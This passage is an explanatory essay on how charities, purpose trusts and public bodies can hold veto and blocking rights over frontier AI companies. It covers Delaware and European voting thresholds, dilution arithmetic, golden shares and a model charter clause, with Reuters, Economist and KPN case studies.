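# Veto and blocking rights for mission-bound bodies in frontier AI companies

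## How control of a company can be separated from ownership

A company's owners usually control it, but the law allows control to be separated from ownership. A charity, a trust or a government can own a small part of a company, or nothing of financial value, and still have the legal power to block its sale, replace its directors or hold back a product. A mission-bound body is a charity, purpose trust or public authority that holds such rights to protect a stated purpose. The right is often a veto right, which is a legal power to stop a specified decision but not to make it.

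Two of the companies that build the most capable AI models separate control from ownership. A trust elects most of the board of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and a charity holds special shares in OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) noted that both companies pair a controlling mission body with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside stockholders' financial interests.

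Both are also Delaware corporations, so the rules that apply to them are largely Delaware's. Under the internal affairs doctrine, only the state of incorporation governs how a company's directors and stockholders deal with one another. Open Casebook's *The Delaware General Corporation Law*, a chapter of an online law textbook, explains that the US Supreme Court recognised the doctrine in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* in 1982. California law therefore does not generally govern these dealings at Anthropic, even though the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its planned public share sale, gives a San Francisco address.

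### Who decides what

Stockholders elect a board of directors. The board sets policy and appoints and oversees the chief executive and other officers, who run the business from day to day. Beyond electing the board, stockholders have a say only in a few fundamental acts that require their approval by statute; *Functions And Powers Of Directors* gives charter amendments as an example.

Section 141(a) in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* puts the business and affairs of every corporation under the direction of its board, "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the charter. So stockholders have no right to manage daily operations, though they can change the board. Delaware's guide to its corporate law also lists long-term strategy and the hiring and firing of executives among the board's decisions.

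The charter (formally the certificate of incorporation) is the founding document that a company files with the state. It binds the company and all its stockholders, including those who buy shares later without reading it. Under section 141(a), if a charter gives some of the board's powers to someone else, that person exercises them. A charter can also let one class of stock elect one or more directors, and can give some directors more votes than others. When a class elects a director, only that class can remove the director without cause. A charter can therefore let a trust with a single special share choose half the board, and the other stockholders cannot remove those directors merely because they dislike them.

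### Splitting money, votes and consent

An ordinary share gives its owner both a claim on the company's money and a vote. A charter can separate the two by creating classes of stock with different rights. Under Anthropic's planned structure, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, strategic business partners hold shares with no general voting rights, while the trust holds a share that elects directors but carries no economic rights.

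A company can also separately grant a consent right, which is a promise in a charter or contract that the company will not take a listed step without the holder's approval. Venture capital investors routinely ask for these rights. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the normal start-up bargain, in which investors get board seats and preferred shares, and the shares often come with a veto over certain significant actions. One charter on CapEdge, a database of company filings, requires the consent of holders of at least 60% of the preferred stock before the company creates a new class of shares or changes the number it may issue. Mission-bound bodies use these long-established tools, but they are unusual holders because they want something other than a financial return.

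A package of such rights can give control of a company to investors who own a minority of its stock. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) describes a recent example at MPower Financing, a company that helps international students pay for their studies. MPower was short of cash, and two existing lenders, who held 25.5% of its common stock, offered a rescue in return for the right to name seven directors, a majority of the board. They also got consent rights over stock issues, new debt, mergers, charter changes, the size of the board, the hiring and firing of management, and any bankruptcy filing. Their loans could convert into shares that would raise their stake to about 85% of the company, but the governance rights did not depend on their owning that much.

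### Fiduciary duty and the public benefit corporation

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty and care, to the corporation and its stockholders, regardless of who appointed them. A director elected by a trust therefore cannot simply follow the trust's orders. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) describes the duty as one to protect the corporation's interests and act in the stockholders' best interests. Trustees owe a similar duty under the terms of their trust, and a controlling stockholder, one with enough voting or appointment power to dominate the company, sometimes owes a fiduciary duty as well.

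The directors of an ordinary company must seek to maximise long-term value for stockholders, and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end, as Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) explains. This makes it difficult for the company to pursue a mission. A board that gave up a profitable product purely for the public's sake would find the decision hard to defend legally.

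Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter, and its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit.

MPower was a PBC, and its rescue led to the first court ruling on what the balancing duty means. Other stockholders sued the committee of directors that had approved the deal, arguing that it had not searched properly for a better one. The conversion price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round in 2021. On 29 July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, dismissed the case, *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must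 seek the best value reasonably available, a rule known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. The court held that this duty does not fit a PBC, whose directors have other interests to balance. It then applied a statutory safe harbour, under which a balancing decision satisfies a director's duties if it is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, expect the ruling to give PBC boards significant protection and flexibility.

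The safe harbour helps directors who want to put a mission ahead of price, but it looks just as useful to directors who want to do the reverse, provided they inform themselves and have no conflict of interest. MPower's committee won, as Cooley points out, because the plaintiffs attacked only the search for a better price and never alleged a failure to consider the other interests, so the committee did not have to prove that it had balanced them well.

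PBC status also gives no outsider a veto. The statute states that directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, and only stockholders above a minimum holding can sue over the balancing duty. A PBC must report on its progress at least every two years, but only to its stockholders. The public sees the report only if the charter or bylaws require it or the company chooses to publish it. PBC status is also fairly easy to give up, because since 2020 Delaware has not required a supermajority vote (a threshold above one half, such as two thirds) to convert out of it.

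Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* draws the same conclusion about the company's own legal form. It says that PBC status makes it permissible for directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them directly accountable to anyone except stockholders. "Permissible" is probably a fair description of how the duty works in practice, given the safe harbour and the limits on who can sue, even though the statute says directors "shall" balance. Anyone who wants the mission to have a defender outside the board has to give somebody a separate right.

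### Who can hold the rights

A charity, such as OpenAI's foundation, is one candidate to hold control of a company. A charity has to use what it owns, including shares, to serve its charitable purposes.

A purpose trust exists to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit named people. Trust law traditionally disfavored these trusts because they have no beneficiary to complain if the trustees misbehave. Delaware's statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, allows a trust for any declared purpose that is possible to attain, charitable or not. In place of a beneficiary, an "enforcer" appointed by the trust's terms or the Court of Chancery holds the trustees to the purpose. Lawyers also use purpose trusts to hold ordinary businesses. The Oregon State Bar (2025) describes them as a tool for steward-ownership, in which the people who make the business decisions do not gain directly from higher profits.

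A public authority, such as a ministry or a state investment fund, can hold the same kinds of rights. Its purpose comes from legislation or government policy and may change when the government changes.

A founder's supervoting shares also separate votes from money, but they work differently from a trust. Anthropic plans to have both. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that its seven co-founders will act through a company called Founder LLC, whose single share carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. The filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Each founder also owns more than 240 million ordinary shares, whereas the trustees have no financial interest in the company. Stockholders may generally vote in their own interest, within the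 limits the law sets for controlling stockholders, while trustees must follow the trust's purpose. The founders' power also depends on particular people staying, whereas a trust can replace its trustees. If fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins and the special share then lapses, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

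### Which decisions matter, and which reach a vote

At a frontier AI developer, a mission-bound body would care about at least these decisions:

- Sale or merger. The board negotiates the deal and normally has to put it to the stockholders.
- Change of purpose. A PBC's purpose is in its charter, so rewriting it takes a charter amendment and a stockholder vote.
- New share issues. The board can issue shares up to the number that the charter authorises. Raising that number normally takes a vote.
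- Moving the state of incorporation. This too normally takes a vote, and it matters more than it sounds, because a move replaces the law under which every other right operates.
- Choice of chief executive. The board decides.
- Starting a large training run, the long and expensive computation that produces a new model. The board or the executives decide.
- Releasing a model. Again, the board or the executives decide.

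Stockholders normally vote only on the sale, the change of purpose, the share issue and the move to another state. Delaware's statute has no category for training runs or model releases, so they count as ordinary business, however large the consequences. An investor with 40% of the votes could block a merger that needed a two-thirds vote but would have no say in a model release. Even a majority holder could do little about the release except replace the board, probably too late to stop it.

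The stockholder votes also have gaps. MPower's financing shifted control without being a merger, so a veto that covered only mergers would not have applied to it. Anyone drafting a veto has to consider the forms a transaction might take as well as its usual legal name.

A veto over models therefore has to be set up deliberately. Five main devices can give a body some control over a company, and some come much closer than others to covering decisions about models.

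| Device | What it can stop | What it cannot stop | Where the right sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking minority: under half the votes, but enough to defeat a supermajority resolution | Any proposal that needs the supermajority | Anything that a simple majority can pass, or that the board decides alone | The statute or charter clause that sets the threshold |
| Veto share (golden share): often a single share with little or no economic value | The decisions on its list, which can include a model release | Anything off the list | The charter |
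| Contractual consent right | The steps that the contract names | Steps the contract leaves out; a breach may end in a lawsuit after the event | An agreement between the company and the holder |
| Appointment right: a power to elect or remove directors | Nothing directly; the holder can choose directors likely to refuse | A decision that its own appointees support | The charter, usually through a special class of stock |
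| Committee with power to halt a release | A release or training run within its mandate | Matters outside its mandate, such as a merger | A board resolution, the bylaws or the charter |

The committee comes closest to the daily work of an AI developer. Delaware lets a board give a committee of directors all of the board's powers to manage the business, including the power to stop a model. The same law bars the committee from approving anything that must go to stockholders, so it cannot replace a veto over a sale. A board that sets up a committee by resolution can ordinarily change its members or abolish it the same way, unless the charter or a binding agreement provides otherwise. Fan and Nguyen would address this by amending corporate law to require a board-level safety committee at AI start-ups. That would stop a board from abolishing the committee, but someone would still have to choose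 its members.

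## Blocking minorities: vetoes that come from counting votes

A blocking minority is a holding of less than half the votes that can defeat a resolution requiring a supermajority. Unlike a safety committee, which someone has to set up, it can arise without anyone planning it, because it depends only on how many votes a holder has and how many a proposal needs.

Suppose a resolution needs at least a fraction *t* of the votes, and one holder has a fraction *s*. If everyone else votes in favour, the proposal gets 1 − *s*. It fails if that is less than *t*, so the holder can block it alone when

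*s* > 1 − *t*

With a 75% threshold, the holder needs more than 25% of the votes to block, because if it has exactly 25%, the remaining 75% is enough to pass the decision. With a two-thirds threshold, the holder needs more than one third. A simple majority means more than half the votes, so a holder with exactly 50% can block alone, but one with less needs others to vote the same way. A legislature can also change the threshold for a single company, as Germany did with the special law that lets the state of Lower Saxony block some decisions at Volkswagen with a fifth of the votes.

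### The default thresholds

In the UK, section 283 of the *Companies Act 2006* defines a special resolution as one passed by a majority of at least 75%. LegalVision's *What is a Special Resolution in England and Wales?* lists changing the articles of association (the British counterpart of a charter), reducing the share capital and changing the company's name among the decisions that need one. LexisNexis notes that an ordinary resolution passes with just over 50%, so a shareholder with a quarter of the votes cannot block it alone.

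Germany also uses a three-quarters majority. For a German stock corporation (*Aktiengesellschaft*, or AG), Chambers' *Shareholders Rights and Shareholder Activism 2025* (2025) lists capital increases, changes to the articles, mergers, transformations and agreements between companies in a group as decisions that need this majority. The articles can set a different majority for their own amendment. For the private company form, the GmbH, the statute translated in *§ 53 Form of amendment to articles of association* requires three quarters of the votes cast to amend the articles, and the articles may add further requirements.

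A French public limited company (*société anonyme*, or SA) needs two thirds of the votes to change its articles and a simple majority for ordinary decisions, as a summary table from the textbook publisher Vuibert shows. In the more flexible *société par actions simplifiée* (SAS), the articles set the conditions for collective decisions, according to an argument quoted in a 2024 judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. An investor in an SAS therefore has to read the articles before assuming that a third of the votes can block a decision.

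Delaware's threshold is much lower. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a charter amendment, a merger, a sale of substantially all the assets or a dissolution needs a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote. Most other stockholder decisions need only a majority of the shares present at the meeting, and directors win election with a plurality, meaning the most votes.

| Type of company | Default threshold | Holding that blocks | Main decisions covered | What the threshold counts |
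|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK company | At least 75% | More than 25% | Changes to the articles, capital reductions, change of name, setting aside pre-emption rights | Votes cast at a meeting, or all eligible votes for a written resolution |
| German AG | At least 75% | More than 25% | Changes to the articles, capital increases, mergers, transformations, intercompany agreements | Share capital represented at the meeting |
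| French SA | Two thirds | More than one third | Changes to the articles | Votes cast |
| Delaware corporation | More than half | 50% | Charter amendments, mergers, sale of substantially all assets, dissolution | All outstanding stock entitled to vote |

### Raising the bar in a Delaware charter

A Delaware company can still have blocking minorities, but only if its charter creates them. Section 102(b)(4) of the Delaware Code lets a charter require a larger vote than the statute does for any corporate action. If a charter required 75% of the outstanding stock to approve a merger or a change of purpose, a foundation holding 26% could block either.

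Section 242(b)(4) then requires the same greater vote to alter or repeal the clause. Without that rule, holders of 51% could delete the 75% requirement in one vote and approve the merger in the next.

A charter that requires a 75% vote for amendments may not protect a minority if it does not mention mergers. Under section 251 of the Delaware Code, a merger needs only a simple majority by default, and the merger agreement can rewrite the surviving company's charter. The majority could therefore try to amend the charter by merging the company with an empty subsidiary. A careful drafter would apply the 75% threshold to mergers too.

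Section 102(b)(4) also lets a charter require more directors than usual to approve a decision. Such a clause can cover decisions about models, which stockholder thresholds cannot. Suppose a charter requires six of a company's seven directors to approve each model release. Any two directors could then block a release. A trust that appointed two directors could hope they would block a dangerous model, but it could not order them to.

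### How new shares end a block

A holder's percentage falls whenever the company issues shares to somebody else. Suppose a foundation owns 26 of a company's 100 shares, and important decisions need 75% of the votes. If the company issues four new shares to an investor, the foundation owns 26 of 104 shares, or exactly 25%, and can no longer block those decisions alone.

To put this generally, let *n* be the number of new shares as a fraction of the old ones. A holder who started with *s* and buys none of the new shares ends with *s*/(1 + *n*). The block ends when that figure falls to 1 − *t*, which happens at

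*n* = *s*/(1 − *t*) − 1

For the foundation, 0.26/0.25 − 1 gives 0.04, the 4% in the example. A holder with 30% would keep its block until the new shares reached 20% of the old ones, and a holder with 40% until they reached 60%. A small share issue can therefore end the block of a holder just above the threshold, while a few extra percentage points let a holder keep its block through a much larger issue.

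If investors pay the current price per share, *n* is the money raised divided by the company's value before the funding round. A developer worth $1 trillion would end the foundation's blocking minority by raising $40 billion. As the valuation rises, each dollar raised dilutes the holder less, but the holder does not regain the voting share it lost in earlier rounds.

Dilution compounds over repeated funding rounds. If new investors take 10% of the enlarged company in each round, existing holders keep nine tenths of their previous percentage. A 40% stake falls to 36% after one round, 26.2% after four and 23.6% after five, which is below the blocking level. Issuing shares to employees or to buy other companies also dilutes the stake. Section 251(f) of the Delaware Code lets a company that survives a merger issue new common stock of up to 20% of its existing common stock without a stockholder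 vote, if its charter and existing shares stay the same. A deal at that limit would take the foundation from 26% to 21.7%.

### What would protect the holder

The traditional protection is a pre-emption right, which lets existing holders buy enough of each new issue to keep their percentage. UK shareholders have this right by default. Part 17 of the Companies Act, *A company's share capital*, allows the company to set the right aside by special resolution, which a holder of more than 25% of the votes can defeat. In Delaware, section 102(b)(3) gives a stockholder no pre-emptive right unless the charter expressly grants one.

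Even with the right to buy new shares, the foundation would need cash to keep its 26%. It would have to buy $10.4 billion of shares in the $40 billion round. Few charities have that much money, and those that do might struggle to justify spending it to maintain a voting percentage.

The usual venture capital anti-dilution clause would not preserve the foundation's share of the votes if the developer's share price keeps rising. It normally adjusts the price at which an investor's preferred shares convert into ordinary ones, and only if the company later sells shares for less than the investor paid. The foundation would need a stronger clause that gave it free shares in every round. This would dilute the other investors, who would probably resist.

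A fixed voting percentage costs the foundation much less, because its financial stake can shrink while its share of the votes stays the same. Under section 151(a) of the Delaware Code, a class of stock can carry whatever voting powers the charter states. Under section 212(a), if shares carry more or less than one vote each, the statute's majorities refer to votes, not shares. A charter could therefore give the foundation's class 26% of the votes however many other shares the company issued, much as Anthropic plans to do for its founders. The foundation would also need a supermajority clause, because 26% of the votes alone can't block a decision that requires only a simple majority.

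### Who turns up, and who counts

Some thresholds apply to the votes cast and others to all outstanding shares, and the choice can change whether a resolution passes.

Suppose a foundation holds 20 of 100 shares and a proposal needs 75% to pass. The foundation votes against, holders of 70 shares vote in favour, and holders of the other 10 don't vote. If the 75% is measured against votes cast, the proposal has 70 out of 90, or 77.8%, and passes. If it is measured against all outstanding shares, the proposal has 70 out of 100 and fails. Measuring against outstanding shares therefore has the same effect as counting every unvoted share as a vote against.

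Suppose the foundation holds a fraction *s* of all shares, a fraction *v* of all shares vote, including the foundation's, and a proposal needs a fraction *t* to pass. The foundation can block the proposal when *s* > *v*(1 − *t*) if the threshold applies to votes cast, and when *s* > *v* − *t* if it applies to outstanding shares. With a 75% threshold and 90% turnout, it needs more than 22.5% of all shares in the first case and more than 15% in the second. At 80% turnout, it needs more than 20% and more than 5%. Below 75% turnout, a proposal that needs 75% of the outstanding shares cannot pass even if nobody opposes it.

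A mission-bound body cannot rely on low turnout. A company that badly wants a proposal to pass can spend money persuading absent holders to vote, and a private company with a few dozen investors may have almost full turnout already. When only votes cast count, the body also has to vote, because its absence would remove its votes from the total and make the proposal easier to pass.

Delaware requires a majority of outstanding stock to approve a charter amendment, which gives a minority holder some help. If a foundation with 26% of the shares opposes an amendment, the board needs yes votes from about 68% of the remaining shares. That can be hard to reach at a company with many small investors who don't vote.

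In 2023 Delaware weakened this protection for increases in the number of authorised shares, the charter amendment that matters most to dilution. The Delaware Courts explain in an opinion about the company Tilray that the drafters wanted to make such increases easier. If the class of shares is listed on a national stock exchange, section 242(d)(2) of the Delaware Code now requires only that votes for the increase exceed votes against. The foundation's 26% alone would stop the increase only if other holders cast no more than 26% of the company's votes in favour.

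A charter can keep the older, higher requirement, but only if it says so expressly. Many charters contain a clause that lets a majority of all voting stock change the authorised number of shares without a separate class vote. A provision effective from 1 August 2026 clarifies that such a clause does not by itself preserve the higher requirement. A mission-bound body that holds shares in a developer would need to check this wording before the developer lists.

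### A quarter of an AI developer

Under Delaware's default voting thresholds, a stake of about a quarter is not enough by itself to block a merger or a charter change. The OpenAI Foundation held roughly a quarter of the company's equity after the 2025 restructuring, so it could not block either with that stake alone. At Anthropic, the founders' planned 50.1% would let them win any general stockholder vote that needs only a simple majority, so an outside investor could not block one even with all the remaining votes.

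A quarter of the votes can block more in Germany. A public investment fund with 26% of an AI developer organised as an AG could block a merger, a change to the articles or a capital increase, including one that would dilute its stake enough to end its block. However, shareholders can approve capital increases in advance, which is known as authorised capital. According to Mondaq's *Aquisition of German Publicly Traded Companies*, they can authorise management to increase the capital by up to 50% over as long as five years, and to restrict existing holders' right to subscribe. A fund that bought in after such a vote could fall from 26% to 17.3% without another shareholder vote.

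In a French SA, the fund's 26% would be enough to block only if turnout fell below 78%, because blocking takes more than a third of the votes cast. If the developer were an SAS, the fund would have to negotiate a blocking right when it invested.

None of these default thresholds covers a model release, but the German fund would have some indirect influence over one, because a developer that needs new capital to pay for its next model may need the fund's vote to raise it. The fund could demand safety commitments in return. But blocking the new capital would also hurt the fund's own investment, and the company might borrow instead. A Delaware board with enough authorised shares could issue them without a shareholder vote.

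## Veto shares: consent rights attached to a single share

A company that has issued a veto share needs the holder's consent for every step that the charter lists, even if the step does not go to a stockholder vote. The right does not depend on how many votes the holder has, so new share issues do not weaken it. A blocking minority, by contrast, has to be large and covers only decisions that go to a stockholder vote.

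Governments also use veto shares. The US government, for example, holds a golden share in the steelmaker US Steel. Private bodies have held similar rights for decades, and some have had to decide whether to reject a buyer.

### How to build one in Delaware

A veto share would be the only share in its own class of stock. Section 151(a), in the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends*, lets a charter give a class its own voting powers and special rights. The charter would list the steps that need the shareholder's approval, and the share would carry no dividends and no general vote. The single shares that Anthropic plans for its trust and its founders are different because they elect directors and carry general votes.

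The list of actions that require the share's consent has to cover every legal route to the same result. In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989), preferred stockholders had a class vote on charter amendments that would harm them, but the Delaware Court of Chancery held that they had no such vote when the harm came through a merger. The Delaware Supreme Court went the other way in *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), because the charter in that case gave preferred holders a vote on harmful changes "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The terms of a veto share need the same wording.

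The other stockholders must also be unable to remove the share's rights by amending the charter. Section 242(b)(2), in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, gives a class a separate vote on any amendment that would adversely change its powers, preferences or special rights, even if the charter gives the class no other vote. The holder of a class's only share can therefore block such an amendment alone.

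A common clause removes a class's separate vote on changes to its own authorised number of shares. Applying it to a veto share would be a serious mistake, because the majority could then authorise two more veto shares, the board could issue them to holders friendly to it, and the original holder might lose every class vote by two to one.

The statutory class vote is also narrow. In a January 2024 opinion, the Delaware Supreme Court considered charter amendments at Fox and Snap that shielded officers from some damages claims. Holders of non-voting stock argued that they deserved a class vote because they were losing the power to sue. The court disagreed, because the statute protects the particular rights that a charter gives to a class, and the power to sue belongs to stockholders generally. A trust with a veto share would face the same difficulty if the company rewrote its mission, because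 the mission isn't a right of the share, even if it is the only reason the trust holds it. The charter therefore has to list a change of purpose explicitly among the actions that need the trust's consent.

The charter should name the holder of the veto share and restrict transfers, so that the wrong person cannot acquire the veto. Section 202 of the Delaware Code allows such restrictions, but they bind a buyer who did not know of them only if the share certificate, or the equivalent notice, mentions them conspicuously. A charter can also tie the rights to the identity of the holder. At the dating company Bumble, each share carries ten votes if the founder or the investment firm Blackstone owns it and one vote otherwise, an arrangement that Vice Chancellor Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery upheld in 2023. It is safer to make any unapproved transfer void than to make the veto lapse when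 anyone but the trust holds the share, because a lapse would let the company get rid of the veto by persuading the trust to sell.

The charter also needs a rule for when the veto ends. A patient buyer can wait out a fixed date, but a veto with no end lets a body that has lost its competence or sense of purpose block decisions forever. The better trigger is usually an event, such as the company ceasing to develop the kind of model the veto was meant to control. Section 151(b) lets a charter give the company an option to redeem stock, but the charter should not give it that option on a veto share, because the company would use it to remove the veto once the veto became inconvenient.

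Section 141(d) lets a charter make a class's right to elect directors conditional. Preferred stockholders, for example, often gain the right to elect some directors if the company misses enough dividends. A veto share could give its holder a similar right as a penalty if the company acts without the holder's consent.

### A model clause for an AI developer

Put together in plain words, the terms might read like this. A real charter would need much longer definitions.

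> The company has one Class V share, which only the Trust may hold. Any other transfer is void. The share pays no dividend and has no vote except under this clause. The company must have the Trust's written consent before it (a) merges with another company, sells or exclusively licenses most of its business, or issues shares or grants rights that would let any person or group cast more than half the votes or choose more than half the directors; (b) changes the public benefit stated in its charter, stops being a public benefit corporation, or moves to another state or country; or (c) gives anyone outside the company access to a model that the Evaluator has rated at Risk Level 3 or above, or has not rated. This requirement applies whether the company acts directly, through a subsidiary, by merger or otherwise. The company and the Trust choose the Evaluator together and can replace it only together.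 The risk levels are those in the schedule to this charter, and changing them needs the Trust's consent. The company must send the Trust the full proposal and any report by the Evaluator. The Trust has 30 days to answer on a proposal under (a) or (b) and 10 days on one under (c). Silence counts as refusal. If the company acts without a consent it needs, the Trust may elect a majority of the directors for the next two years. These rights, and the Class V share itself, can change only with the Trust's consent. They end if the company goes five years without developing a model at Risk Level 2 or above.

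The release term makes a stockholder's right depend on a finding by an outside evaluator. Delaware's Section 151(a) permits this in principle. It allows the rights of a class to depend on facts outside the charter, including a decision by another person or body, as long as the charter clearly states how those facts operate. Delaware law separately limits when a charter or contract may take a decision of this kind away from the board.

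### Where the arguments would start

The purpose term is the easiest to apply because anyone can compare the old wording with the new, and the company has to file the amendment with the state. But the clause would give the Trust no say if the company neglected its purpose without amending it.

A sale of the whole company is nearly as clear. Partial sales, and deals after which the company still exists, are harder to classify. Delaware courts have already had to decide what counts as "substantially all" of a company's assets, and they consider how important the assets are to the business as well as how much they are worth. The phrase "most of its business" in the model clause would lead to similar disputes.

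AI developers have also transferred staff and technology without selling the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the start-up Inflection AI, and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, largely for a licence to its models. The licence was reportedly non-exclusive, so the model clause would not have covered the deal. A drafter could extend the clause to any transaction in which one buyer hires more than, say, a third of the research staff, but the next deal would probably take some other form.

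"Release" is by far the hardest term to define. Suppose the evaluator rates a model at Level 2 and the company then connects it to new tools or trains it further on a narrow subject. Someone has to decide whether that makes it a new model that needs a new rating. Access is also a matter of degree, since a company might give a model to ten business partners, or let its own staff use it for months, before anyone calls it released. The model clause counts giving access to ten partners as a release but does not cover internal use, though a dangerous model could also do harm inside the company.

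A test result near the threshold may depend on how hard the evaluator tried to bring out the model's abilities, and the company controls much of the access and information the evaluator needs. To address this, the clause treats an unrated model as over the threshold, which gives the company a reason to cooperate. It also freezes the definitions, because a developer that can rewrite its own risk levels can escape the veto without breaching it. But frozen definitions go out of date, perhaps within a year in this field, and the Trust would then need its own technical staff to negotiate updates.

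### Reuters and the Thomson merger

The owners of the news agency Reuters, mostly newspaper publishers in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, took it public in 1984. To keep the Trust Principles, a set of rules on independence and freedom from bias from 1941, they issued a single Founders Share to a new company whose directors act as trustees. The share let the trustees limit any shareholder to 15% of Reuters and veto certain changes to its constitution (Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company, 2018). A shareholder who went over the limit would lose the votes on the holding until Reuters' board had arranged the sale of the excess.

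The trustees enforced the limit against Rupert Murdoch, the newspaper proprietor, who was also a Reuters director. Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, then chairman of the trustees, said in a 2014 interview in The Baron's *Principles and power* that when Murdoch's stake passed 15%, the trustees told him to sell down or they would do it for him, possibly at a worse price, and he sold. Ellemann-Jensen heard this from his predecessor, so the exchange may be embellished, but Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company also credits the trustees' refusal to relax the limit with defeating attacks on Reuters' independence.

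In 2007 the Canadian information group Thomson proposed to buy Reuters. The deal would give Woodbridge, the Thomson family's investment company and Thomson's controlling shareholder, a majority of the combined group. The Founders Share existed to prevent such control, since the first of the Trust Principles is that Reuters must never pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction.

The trustees agreed to the deal. Ellemann-Jensen explained that another of the principles committed Reuters to spending enough to stay a leading news business, and by then it no longer had the money. He recalled that French Impressionist paintings hung on the wall at his first trustees' meeting. The paintings were gone by the second meeting, and the building was gone by the third. He said the trustees could have refused the deal, but Reuters would then have continued "down the drain". When the interviewer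 suggested that the episode proved the trustees powerless, he conceded that the interviewer had a point.

In return, Woodbridge promised the trustees that it would use its votes to support the principles, and that it would not transfer its shares without their consent to anyone who had not made the same promise. If its stake falls to 35% or below, the old rights apply again. If anyone else holds 15% or more without the trustees' approval, or tries to gain control at 30%, the trustees can use the Founders Share's special votes. These give them enough votes, alone or with approved holders, to cancel out the buyer's votes or decide any resolution.

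In 2018 the trustees also gained a right of consent over any material transaction involving the Reuters news business. The right was part of the arrangements when Thomson Reuters sold 55% of its financial data business, renamed Refinitiv, to a group led by Blackstone. The business was an important customer for Reuters news, and the arrangements also included a 30-year news contract with Refinitiv. The trustees supported the sale. Thomson Reuters' *The Trust Principles* still lists the consent right. The trustees' company announced a new chairman in January 2026.

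The Reuters veto therefore stopped a shareholder from gradually exceeding the ownership limit but did not stop a full takeover. The legal right looks much the same in both episodes, but the consequences of refusing differed. The trustees could turn Murdoch away without hurting Reuters, whereas they believed the agency would decline if they turned Thomson away. Their mission also had a commercial part, which gave them a principled reason to approve the takeover. A trust whose purpose includes keeping an AI developer at the frontier could face the same choice when the developer runs short of money for its next model.

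### The Economist's trustees

The Economist has four trustees who are independent of its shareholders and its board. According to The Economist Group's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), they approve the appointment of the editor-in-chief and the chairman, changes to fundamental provisions of the company's articles, and transfers of two classes of special shares, "A" and "B". The trustees have no ordinary vote, receive no dividends and fill their own vacancies. Holders of the special shares choose the directors. The "A" holders choose up to seven, and the "B" holder, Exor, the investment company of Italy's Agnelli family, chooses up to six.

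The articles also limit how much control a buyer can gain. No shareholder may hold a majority of the company or cast more than 20% of the votes, as Tobitt (2025) notes in *The Economist reveals revenue growth as Rothschild stake up for sale*. Exor owns 43.4% of the shares, but the voting limit prevents it from outvoting all the other shareholders. Exor increased its holding in 2015, when the publisher Pearson sold its 50% stake for £469 million. Exor paid £287 million of that for ordinary shares and all the "B" shares, and The Economist Group bought back the rest.

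The trustees' approval right came up again in 2026 because Lynn Forester de Rothschild wanted to sell her family's stake of about 27%. The stake included "A" shares, so the trustees had to approve the sale. Tani (2026), in *Storied, faceless, and stubbornly profitable*, reported that she had pressed unsuccessfully for higher profit margins and dividends. Her family missed its own January deadline for a sale. Some people wondered whether the price was too high, and others whether the trustees could agree on a buyer. The German publisher Axel Springer looked at the stake and got the impression that the family and the paper wanted a passive owner who would please the trustees.

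The buyer was Stephen Smith, a Canadian financier. The Irish Times' *Canadian billionaire Stephen Smith buys 27% stake in The Economist* (2026) reported that the stake would give him a say in appointing directors. The Economist Group's *Stephen Smith and Smith Financial Corporation acquire minority stake* (2026) announced that the sale had closed on 23 April and quoted Smith praising the company's editorial independence. The announcement does not mention the trustees, but the transfer of the "A" shares required their approval.

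So the trustees did not publicly refuse anyone. If Tani's sources are right, their influence came earlier, when potential buyers worked out who would be acceptable to the trustees and some lost interest. This effect is hard to measure because a high price also discourages buyers. But one would expect a well-known veto to work this way, and a count of refusals would mostly miss it.

The power to approve the editor is probably just as important, because it gives the trustees a say over who makes the daily decisions. A list of forbidden transactions could never cover those decisions in enough detail.

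### KPN and América Móvil

The Dutch telecoms company KPN used a different defence, giving an independent foundation an option to buy a large block of preference shares. The foundation had no day-to-day veto, but if a threat appeared, it could exercise the option and become the largest shareholder almost at once. Dutch companies commonly make this affordable by asking such a foundation to pay only a quarter of the shares' nominal value up front.

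On 9 August 2013 América Móvil, the Mexican telecoms group led by Carlos Slim, announced that it would bid for all of KPN, of which it already owned just under 30%. *América Móvil's KPN deal threatened by KPN Foundation* puts the offer at €2.40 a share. Four days after the announcement, the foundation expressed concern about the bidder's intentions. On 29 August it exercised the option and received 4,258,098,272 preference shares (*Press releases*, 2013). These carried 50% of the votes minus one, according to Telecompaper's *KPN foundation blocks America Movil bid* (2013).

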